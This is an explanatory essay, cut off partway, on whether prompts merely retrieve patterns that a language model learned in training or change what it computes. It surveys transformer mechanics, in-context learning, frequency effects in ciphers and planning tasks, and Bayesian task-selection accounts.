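# Do Prompts Retrieve What a Language Model Already Knows, or Change What It Computes?

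## What a prompt is, and three meanings of the claim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it continues. A prompt can contain a question, an instruction, worked examples, a pasted document, or all of these. Prompt engineering is the practice of trying different wordings, examples and layouts to get better output from a model without retraining it. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 58 techniques for text prompts alone.

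People disagree about why prompting works. Some think a prompt only brings out patterns the model learned from its training text. Others think it selects among tasks the model learned in training, such as translating or summarising. Still others think it changes the computation the model performs, and can make the model do things that weren't in any training text. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it is also about words, since "already there" has at least three meanings and "changes the computation" can mean almost nothing.

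### From prompt to output

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a marker of the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, an early model that is small by present standards, had twelve or more layers, depending on the version.

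Each layer does two main things. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the earlier tokens' vectors in those proportions. A feed-forward network then reworks each token's vector separately. The formula for attention is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

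where Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three transformed versions of the token vectors, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. A model runs many such operations side by side in each layer. One might link a pronoun to a name while another links a verb to its subject.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training, and a prompt does not change them. There can be anywhere from millions to more than a trillion weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt. The word "bank" starts out as the same vector in "she robbed the bank" and "she sat on the river bank", but a few layers later its activations differ because attention has mixed in information from different words. The proportions used in this mixing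 are also activations, although textbooks confusingly call them "attention weights". So the same weights can route information quite differently for different prompts.

At the end of the stack, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. One trip through the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The whole text, new token included, then serves as the prompt for the next pass. Schulhoff and colleagues give the standard way of writing this, as a product of conditional probabilities:

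p(answer | prompt) = p(a₁ | prompt) × p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × p(a₃ | prompt, a₁, a₂) × …

A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes, and the last pass draws on the 199 tokens the model has already written. In the wide sense, "prompt" includes this earlier output. This is why a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, can count as added computation as well as added words.

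Order also matters. In models of this type, a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones, so an example placed before a question can affect how the model processes the question, but not the reverse.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens long, from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, pretraining raises the sum of log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens; Θ), where uᵢ is the token at position i and Θ stands for the weights. During pretraining the model always continues from the true text, even after a wrong prediction, whereas in use it has to continue from its own output.

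A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not especially good at answering people. Developers therefore train it further, using several methods that van Duijn and colleagues group together as posttraining, all of which change the model's weights. Finetuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, some of them written by larger models. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

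Anyone who claims that a prompt only brings out the training data has to say which data they mean. Chan (2025), in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, points out that reinforcement learning has become a major part of training. It took half of the training computation for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. During this stage, models try sequences of actions that the pretraining data never contained. If "training data" means text that people wrote, a model trained this way may have abilities that came from training but not from any human document. If it also covers the model's own practice attempts, the claim is easier to defend but much harder to check, since developers seldom publish those attempts.

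### Learning a task from the prompt

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so prompting sets up a task so that the right continuation is the answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, illustrate this with the sentence "I missed the bus today." To find out which emotion it expresses, one can add "I felt so" and let the model fill in the next word. This removes the need to train an emotion classifier, but, as they point out, someone has to find wording that works.

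A prompt can also set the task with worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made this method famous. One of the paper's illustrations starts with an instruction to translate English to French, followed by three completed pairs, called demonstrations: "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée", and "plush girafe" (the paper's spelling) with "girafe peluche". The last line contains only "cheese" and an arrow, and the model is supposed to supply "fromage". The paper's terms are still in use: zero-shot for an instruction with no demonstrations, one-shot for one, and few-shot for as many as fit, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100.

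In-context learning means that a model improves at a task because of examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Any adaptation happens in the activations, so it is gone if the next prompt leaves out the examples.

The term "in-context learning" suggests that the model learns something from the prompt. Brown and colleagues write in a footnote that their terms "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises patterns it saw in training. They describe a spectrum between the two and suggest that different tasks fall at different points on it. Translation must come from pretraining, because three example word pairs cannot teach a model French, and "fromage" appears in none of them. Using a made-up word after reading its definition looks more like something the model learns from the prompt, since the word had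 no meaning before. Four years later, Schulhoff and colleagues called the word "learn" misleading, because the examples may only specify a task that training already covered. They also noticed that practitioners tend to use the term for cases where a model does seem to learn something new. The term itself is therefore not evidence for either view.

### Text, facts and procedures

Suppose someone wrote a poem this morning about a broken dishwasher and asked a model to rewrite it in the style of Shakespeare. The model produced fourteen passable lines. Were those lines already in the model before it received the prompt?

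The claim could mean that the text was in the training data. The poem as a whole was not, because the original did not exist until this morning and so neither did a Shakespearean version of it. But the training data surely included the sonnets and centuries of imitations, and a phrase or even a line of the new poem may match something in them. Someone with access to the training data could search for such matches, and the result would depend on how long a match they required.

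The claim could also mean that the weights encode the relevant facts. For example, a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines and rhymes ABAB CDCD EFEF GG. The training text states this in many places, but a model can train on a sentence and retain nothing of it. Researchers who study this call a fact encoded if the model can complete it when given text like the text it learned the fact from. Even then, the model may fail to produce the fact in answer to a differently worded question. Some of what the poem needs, such as the fact that the dishwasher leaked on a Tuesday, is only in the prompt.

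The remaining possibility is that the weights can carry out the procedure, in this case turning any poem into a Shakespearean one. The Shakespeare request comes from Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), which treats "rewrite this in the style of" as a key that picks out a stored program, with the name and the poem as inputs. On this account, the model already had the procedure, even though the output is new. Similarly, a pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, without looking up the answer or learning arithmetic from the key presses.

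So "it was already there" is false of the text of the dishwasher sonnet, true of some of the facts behind it, and quite possibly true of the procedure. People who argue about whether a model "merely retrieves" are often talking about different things among these three, and the boundaries between them are blurred. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, observes that repeating a fact from the training data takes no generalization, imitating a writer's style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot, but that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization. Because style imitation falls in between, the Shakespeare example can show what someone means by "retrieves" but doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

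### Readings that no evidence could refute

If "prompts change the computation" means only that different inputs produce different activations, it is true of every prompt by definition. Adding a stray comma to the dishwasher poem changes the computation in this sense, and so does a prompt that makes the model recite a memorised paragraph word for word. Such a change doesn't show that the prompt gave the model an ability it lacked, just as a change in a calculator's internal state doesn't show that pressing a key gave the calculator a new ability.

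Defenders of the retrieval claim can likewise protect it from counterexamples by broadening what counts as a "pattern". If a model translates a sentence that nobody has written before, they can say it retrieved the pattern of translation. If it follows a rule that an experimenter invented the same day, they can say it retrieved the pattern of following rules, which is common in the training text. Once the general skill of following instructions counts as a pattern, no performance could count against retrieval. *What does it mean that AI is "remixing existing work"?* (2025), a blog post about a closely related claim, gives the example of ChatGPT fusing the names of an invented couple into "Rilyand" and "Zeblyson". Whether that is a remix depends on how small the pieces can be, since even single letters could count. The post concludes that the claim is unverifiable as people usually make it,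 and that seems right for the unqualified version.

A related mistake is to infer what a model cannot do from a description of how it works. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system could not have some capacity because all it does is next-token prediction, or linear algebra. *Beyond Pattern Matching* objects more pointedly that the phrase "pattern matching" names the training objective and leaves out the system that the objective produced. These are good objections to the critic's argument, but they do not show that its conclusion is false. A model trained only to predict tokens might still do little beyond retrieving text, and finding out requires examining the model.

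Comparisons with reference works have a similar weakness. Farrell and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2025 that language models resemble card catalogues more than a true intelligence. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) replies that language models can translate a text or diagnose a patient, which a catalogue or an encyclopedia cannot do. That is a fair objection to the idea that models only look up text. It does not count against the view that they carry out procedures learned in training, because translation and diagnosis are the sort of thing training text would teach.

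### What each position rules out

A version of any of these views is worth testing only if some result would count against it.

For text retrieval, that means saying in advance how large the stored pieces are and how much recombination is allowed. The claim then predicts that a model will do well where its training contained a lot of similar text and badly where it contained little. It rules out reliable success at tasks with no close precedent in training, such as applying a rule that an experimenter picked at random after training ended.

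On the task-selection view, a prompt can lead a model to produce entirely new outputs, but only by selecting a task that the model learned in training. Demonstrations should therefore help until the task is clear, and further ones should add little. If a model mastered an unfamiliar mapping from inputs to outputs, improving steadily as it saw more examples, that would be evidence against this view.

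The claim that prompts change the computation has to mean more than that they change the model's activations. The substantive version is that a prompt supplies something the model needs and could not get by being pointed to a task it already knows, such as a new rule or extra steps of working. This version would be wrong if naming a task always worked as well as explaining it, and if a direct answer were always as accurate as one with the working written out.

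Each of these could be correct about some prompts and wrong about others, as the contrast between French vocabulary and made-up words already suggests. Five questions, all of them open to experiment or proof, decide how far each one reaches:

- Is finding a good prompt a search, and if so, is it a search through phrasings, through learned tasks, or through something larger than either?
- Do models' answers go beyond the training text, and by how much, once someone has fixed what counts as a copy?
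- Do the examples in a prompt identify a task that the model already knows, or can they teach it a new one?
- Why do models fail to state facts that their weights encode, and why does a different prompt sometimes succeed?
- When a model does something under one prompt that it could not do under another, how can anyone tell whether the prompt brought out an existing ability or taught a new one?

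## The view that prompts retrieve patterns from the training text

The retrieval view's best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a paper that has little to do with prompts, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues discussed the risks of ever larger language models. They described such a model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that language pairs form with meaning, but training text contains only the form. On their account, readers supply the meaning, as they do with any fluent text, so fluency is no evidence that the model has it.

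That is a claim about understanding, and it leaves open what happens when someone changes a prompt.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang came closer to an account of prompting in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which compares ChatGPT to lossy compression, a way of saving space that permanently discards part of the original. His first example is a Xerox photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013 to copy a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13 because the copier stored one image for regions that looked alike and reused it. Chiang then imagines compressing all the text on the web to a hundredth of its size. A search for an exact quotation would fail, but an interface could still answer questions with the gist. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and that its false statements resemble the wrong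 room sizes because both are plausible filler where the original is missing. When someone asks for an account of losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, the model interpolates between two kinds of text, much as image software estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gives the most technical version of this view. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Older models usually used a few, while GPT-3.5, by his reckoning, used about 3,000. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word instead of returning a stored record exactly, as a database does. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. A model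 that works this way is not guaranteed to reproduce any of its training text, and it readily mixes sources into text that nobody wrote, so the view can account for a model producing a new poem.

### Prompts as queries

The argument for this view starts from pretraining, which rewards a model only for predicting human text. The weights cannot hold all that text word for word, so they store a lossy summary of its patterns. A prompt acts as a query that narrows this summary to what tends to follow similar words, so improving the prompt means making that query better.

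Take the well-known trick of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, point out that web text already contains worked solutions, such as explanations of school mathematics, and that this phrase reliably brings out text in the same style. They generalise the point. For a task prompt T, there is some extra text PA such that

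Pr(the output solves T | prompt is T + PA) > Pr(the output solves T | prompt is T)

The extra text does not have to mean anything to a human reader. But the inequality does not explain why the text helps, and someone who thinks prompts add computation could accept the inequality too.

The argument is weak where it moves from compression to lookup, as Chiang himself saw. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can reconstruct those sums and solve any others. So weights that compress the training text could contain general procedures. Chiang argued that GPT-3's weights evidently did not. GPT-3 almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits it was right only ten per cent of the time. Its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1, although many web pages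 explain carrying. It had not memorised most of its correct answers either, since few pages contain "245 + 821". Chiang concluded that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic. That was a fair reading of a 2020 model, but it means that whether the view is right depends on what each model has learned in training, which nobody can work out from the training objective alone.

Chiang also said that his analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce text good enough for training new models, since resaving a JPEG makes it worse. This has happened, at least in mathematics and similar fields. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on a reasoning model's verified outputs can match the original and sometimes beat it. Chiang's defenders can still point out that software removed the wrong answers before training, which explains part of the improvement.

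### Common tasks and common answers

The best evidence for this view comes from the effect of frequency on accuracy. If models retrieve patterns from their training text, they should be more accurate when a task or an answer is common in ordinary text, even where frequency ought not to matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks chosen to expose such effects.

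One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding means counting back that number of places, and the method is the same for all 25 possible shifts. Three shifts are much more common online than the rest. Textbooks often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

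The other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, with endings in "-ay" | 39% | An invented variant, with endings in "-uv" | 13% |

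Sorting numbers served as a check. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 sorted in both orders with similar accuracy (82% and 80%).

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher fixed at a shift of 13 and varied the hidden message, using either ordinary sentences from a news site or scrambled strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. When the task was to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% on ordinary sentences and 53% on scrambled ones.

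Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, only the correct answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. An imperfect decoder can't narrow the candidates to one, so it tends to choose the more likely sentence. The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, but McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model calculates the two factors separately.

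GPT-4's mistakes in decoding shift ciphers are the kind we would expect if prompts work as queries. In "their names were chanted for security reasons", it decoded "chanted" as "changed". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it turned a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper into "To be or not to be, that is the question". The wording of the prompt also affected its answers. GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 2, about the political climate influencing a decision, as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, which made words about ciphers more likely in the answer.

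Counting showed the same bias. The models had to say how many words were in a list of up to 100, and GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (0.84) than with the size of that number (0.70). To separate the two effects, the researchers compared lists whose length was a common number with lists of nearly the same length whose number was less common. The lists with common lengths were much easier to count.

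### Practice or storage?

These results show that the training text shaped what the models could do, but not that the models had stored the outputs. The training text very probably did not contain the scrambled sentence about the jungle of dogs, let alone next to its reversed form, yet GPT-4 put more than half of such strings back in order. It must have carried out some procedure, even if unreliably. Typists are also faster and more accurate with English than with random letters, even when they have never seen the page before.

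A later version of the study supports this reply. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models and measured the effect of input probability separately. A system that looked up answers by matching the input against stored text should do badly with rare inputs on every task. In most of the tasks, input probability made little or no difference. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures. No one can work out a birthday from a name, so the fact must have been in the model's training text. Rare inputs therefore reduced accuracy most where recall was the only way to answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were also recalling their answers to the other tasks.

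The reply has limits, though. Anyone who can count back one letter and three letters can count back two. GPT-4's 2% suggests that what it had learned was tied to particular shifts, which is still a kind of stored pattern, even if it isn't stored text. Anthropic's Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, although its accuracy also jumped at 13. Models trained on similar text can therefore differ widely in how broadly they learn, so conclusions about GPT-4 can't be generalized to all language models.

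### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 a selection of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more probable, decoding 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

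Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 did substantially worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13 once the hidden messages were less probable. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version, even when its accuracy was the same. Training by trial and error had reduced o1's dependence on common tasks but had not removed it.

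Planning problems give a comparable result. In Blocksworld, the solver has to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required arrangement. Kambhampati's group also uses a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with identical problems but different names for the objects and actions. Conventional planning programs have no trouble with the change. Kambhampati and colleagues gave models 600 problems of each kind:

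| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The first two models' accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if they had matched each problem to familiar wording. The results from the reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, are harder to explain as retrieval. These models solved hundreds of problems without the usual names, but lost about half their accuracy when only the vocabulary changed. People would probably find the disguised version harder too, so the drop alone does not prove retrieval.

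Kambhampati and colleagues explain the improvement as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". After reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model needs fewer guesses to solve problems that once took many guesses and a checker. This works only if the original model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise the checker has no correct answers to select.

Kambhampati still defended the view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). He placed approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His working hypothesis was that a reasoning model's intermediate text adds words to the context that make a good answer more likely to follow, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. The words need not accurately record how the model reached its answer. His laboratory had found that replacing correct intermediate text with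 incorrect or irrelevant text did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed this kind of research. He told the magazine that a well-known set of negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

By then an OpenAI reasoning model had also solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Kambhampati does not dispute such successes. He thinks models learn what the steps of a solution look like from a huge number of examples, then combine such steps into a result that someone can check. That may be right, but it uses the word "retrieval" very broadly. Chiang meant that the model returns the gist of existing pages, and a proof that no mathematician had found is not in those pages. If retrieval includes assembling learned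 steps into something new, this view is close to the view that prompts select among learned tasks.

### Predictions for new tasks

The original view predicts both how many mistakes a model will make on a task invented after its training ended and what kind they will be. Where a new rule conflicts with a familiar one, the errors should drift towards the familiar answer, as "chanted" drifted to "changed". Tests that alter a well-known rule check this directly, as do attempts to work backwards from outputs to training documents. The view also predicts that restating a problem in standard vocabulary should help more than defining it precisely in invented vocabulary, because only the standard words appear often in the training text.

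In a later, less strict version of this view, Kambhampati expects models to solve new problems in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check answers during training, but only up to a certain length of solution, which he calls the inference horizon. It would be strong evidence against this version if a model solved much longer problems than any it had trained on, stated with invented names, as reliably as a conventional planner does.

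## The view that prompts select among tasks learned in training

GPT-3 scored higher on most tasks when its prompts contained more demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the demonstrations mainly indicate which of its learned tasks the model should perform, and they called this task location. Many readers had concluded that the model was learning the tasks from the prompt, but Reynolds and McDonell argued that a few pairs of sentences cannot teach a model French.

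It follows that demonstrations are replaceable. Any wording that identifies the task equally well should work, even if it includes no demonstrations at all.

Reynolds and McDonell checked this on French-to-English translation. They compared the prompt format from the original GPT-3 paper with a simpler one, which has "French:" and the French sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of their two models got these scores:

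| Prompt format | No demonstrations | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

The simple format did better with no demonstrations than the original format did with ten, and adding one demonstration to the simple format made the translations worse. Judging from the output, the model seemed to treat the example as part of a continuing story, and so carry its meaning into the next translation. This is hard to explain if demonstrations teach translation, but easier if they indicate a task, since an example can indicate the wrong one.

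The evidence is thin, though. Reynolds and McDonell had the resources to test only one task, and translation is about the most favourable choice. The smaller model scored slightly higher with ten demonstrations in the original format (25.1) than with none in the simple format (23.5). OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than any in the table, but technical limits kept Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test.

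Their practical advice follows from the idea that a model predicts how any writer might continue a text. An instruction to translate followed by a French sentence could continue with a translation, or with more French sentences if the text is a list of exercises. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the continuations the user doesn't want. Sometimes a familiar situation does this better than a list of requirements. Someone who asks the model to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes may get a comic dialogue in which it objects to everything. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies all of those requirements.

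### A database that interpolates

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the Shakespeare request, describes a language model as a database made up largely of programs. His starting point is word2vec, a 2013 system from Google that gave each word a vector and placed words that occur together close to each other. Its developers noticed that they could do arithmetic with the vectors:

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) = V(queen)

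Adding one particular vector to the vector for almost any male noun gave a point near its female counterpart, although nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet treats that vector as a very simple program. A language model has many more layers and can store much more complicated functions from vectors to vectors, which he calls vector programs. He thinks there are millions of them, and that a prompt can call up any one of them if it contains the right key.

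Chollet's database is continuous, so unlike an ordinary database, it has usable points between the stored ones. For example, a table of the squares of 1, 2 and 3 has no entry for 2.5. Joining the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) with straight lines gives 6.5 at 2.5. This is close to the true value, 6.25, but the lines don't show the error. Chollet says that interpolation in language models can likewise lead to both generalization and hallucination.

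The programs are continuous too. The prompt "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" leads to a program close, but not identical, to the one for "rewrite". Chollet sees this as another reason prompts need rewording.

Interpolation works less well further from the stored points. Extending the last of those straight lines to 10 gives 44, but the square of 10 is 100. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces a passage in which Chollet accepts that a model can move between its programs but says that this yields only local generalization. He had designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test for broader generalization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

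In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet concluded that older models could only "memorize, fetch, apply", while o3 could combine stored programs into a new one. He guessed that it did so by writing many chains of thought and searching among them for a good one. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he counts such methods among those that let a system reprogram itself for each new task. Chollet therefore no longer thinks his database comparison covers reasoning models, though it still describes what he thinks happens when a model answers directly.

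### The sum over tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues replaced the metaphor of "locating" a task with probabilities. They argued that during pretraining, a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of document it is continuing. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned to infer such hidden properties can do the same with a prompt. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

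Xie and colleagues call the hidden property a latent concept. Treating it as a latent task, and assuming that there is a countable number of them, their formula is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model has learned. The first factor is the probability of the output if the task were certain. The second is the probability that this is the task, given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the second factor:

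p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

Here p(task) is the prior, the probability of the task before the model has read anything.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a model has learned only two tasks that fit a prompt of the form "English word, arrow, another word". One is copying the English word, with a prior of 0.8, and the other is translating it into French, with a prior of 0.2. The prompt contains the demonstration "sea otter → loutre de mer". A demonstration like this has a probability of 0.01 if the task is copying and 0.5 if it is translation. Then

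p(translation | one demonstration) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.1 / 0.108 ≈ 0.926

A second demonstration with the same probabilities multiplies in the same way:

p(translation | two demonstrations) = (0.2 × 0.5²) / (0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.998

If the prompt now ends with "cheese" and an arrow, "fromage" might have a probability of 0.9 if the task is translation and zero if it is copying. Summed over the tasks, its probability is then 0.18 with no demonstrations, 0.83 with one and 0.90 with two. The task-selection view predicts this levelling-off, and even a hundred more demonstrations would not take the probability above 0.9, because that limit depends on how much French the model knows.

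Real prompts are less convenient than this. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of demonstrations is improbable text under every task the model has learned. Xie and colleagues proved that selection can still work, in a setting where each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token from each. They assumed that the language model fits its training text perfectly and that the prompt's task is among those in the training text. As the number of demonstrations grows, the model's error then falls to the lowest possible level if, for every other task,

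information per demonstration that separates the two tasks > error from the unnatural joins between demonstrations

The left side is a sum over the tokens in a demonstration, so longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet.

To test whether trained networks behave this way, the researchers generated about 1,000 documents from five such processes and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. When all the training text came from a single process, demonstrations stopped helping, as expected if there was nothing to select. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10–40%, which fits the simple calculation less well. In the copying and translation example, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

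### Tasks that no prompt can reach

The view's firmest claim is that if a task's prior is zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, since zero times any number is zero.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out its consequences with coins. They trained small networks to predict sequences of coin flips, drawing a new coin for each sequence, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The ideal predictor for this training data estimates the chance of heads as

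(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

In this setting, a prompt is a run of flips at the start of a sequence. Suppose someone wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives an estimate of 20/100, and a few more flips will barely change it. Six flips are too few, because the estimate is 25% with one head and 12.5% with none. In general, Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough prompt can adapt an ideal predictor to any single task with a prior probability above zero.

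Prompting can fail to make a network predict optimally on a mixture of tasks, even when each task has a prior above zero. For example, a coin might land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with each bias equally likely. The best strategy is to predict 50% at first and move quickly towards 20% or 80% as the flips come in. No prompt gets the network to do this. A prompt of mostly tails settles it near one bias and a prompt of mostly heads near the other, while a prompt with equal numbers of each suggests a fair coin, which matches neither bias. Training the weights further solved the problem.

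The researchers also tried soft prompts, which are vectors that training can adjust freely and that need not correspond to any token. Six of these vectors were enough for the single coin, but even 25 failed on the mixture. Soft prompts also made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict coin flips almost as well as the ideal predictor, at least up to the sequence length they were tuned for. This is hard to reconcile with the view that prompts select among learned tasks, because that network had learned none. However, nobody can type a soft prompt, so the result is of little relevance to ordinary prompt engineering.

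The rule about zero priors is harder to apply to a large language model. A coin bias absent from training is not really a new task, because the network has seen biases on either side of it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new when nobody knows the full range of tasks in the training text. Xie and colleagues' small models failed on prompts from processes they had not trained on, but it would take other experiments to settle whether large models can learn an unfamiliar task from demonstrations.

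### Signs of selection inside real models

A model that behaves roughly as Bayes' rule predicts might still be using some other method, such as a collection of rules of thumb. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct posterior probabilities for natural language, so researchers can't compare a model's answers with them.

Researchers can test a model's forecasts for inconsistency without knowing the right answer. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation. Otherwise it could predict which way its forecast would move next, and should already have moved it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violated this condition in three experiments.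 The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues consider the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian false, and they are probably right if it is a claim about the exact calculation. The looser claim that demonstrations shift a model from one learned task towards another could still be true, because it does not require consistent probabilities.

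Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used a technique that Todd and colleagues had published in 2024 to extract "function vectors". It concerns attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the procedure is as follows:

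1. Record each head's average activation on prompts where the model gets the answer right.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Put each head's recorded activation back, one head at a time, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Add up the recorded activations of the 20 heads that help most. The sum is the function vector.

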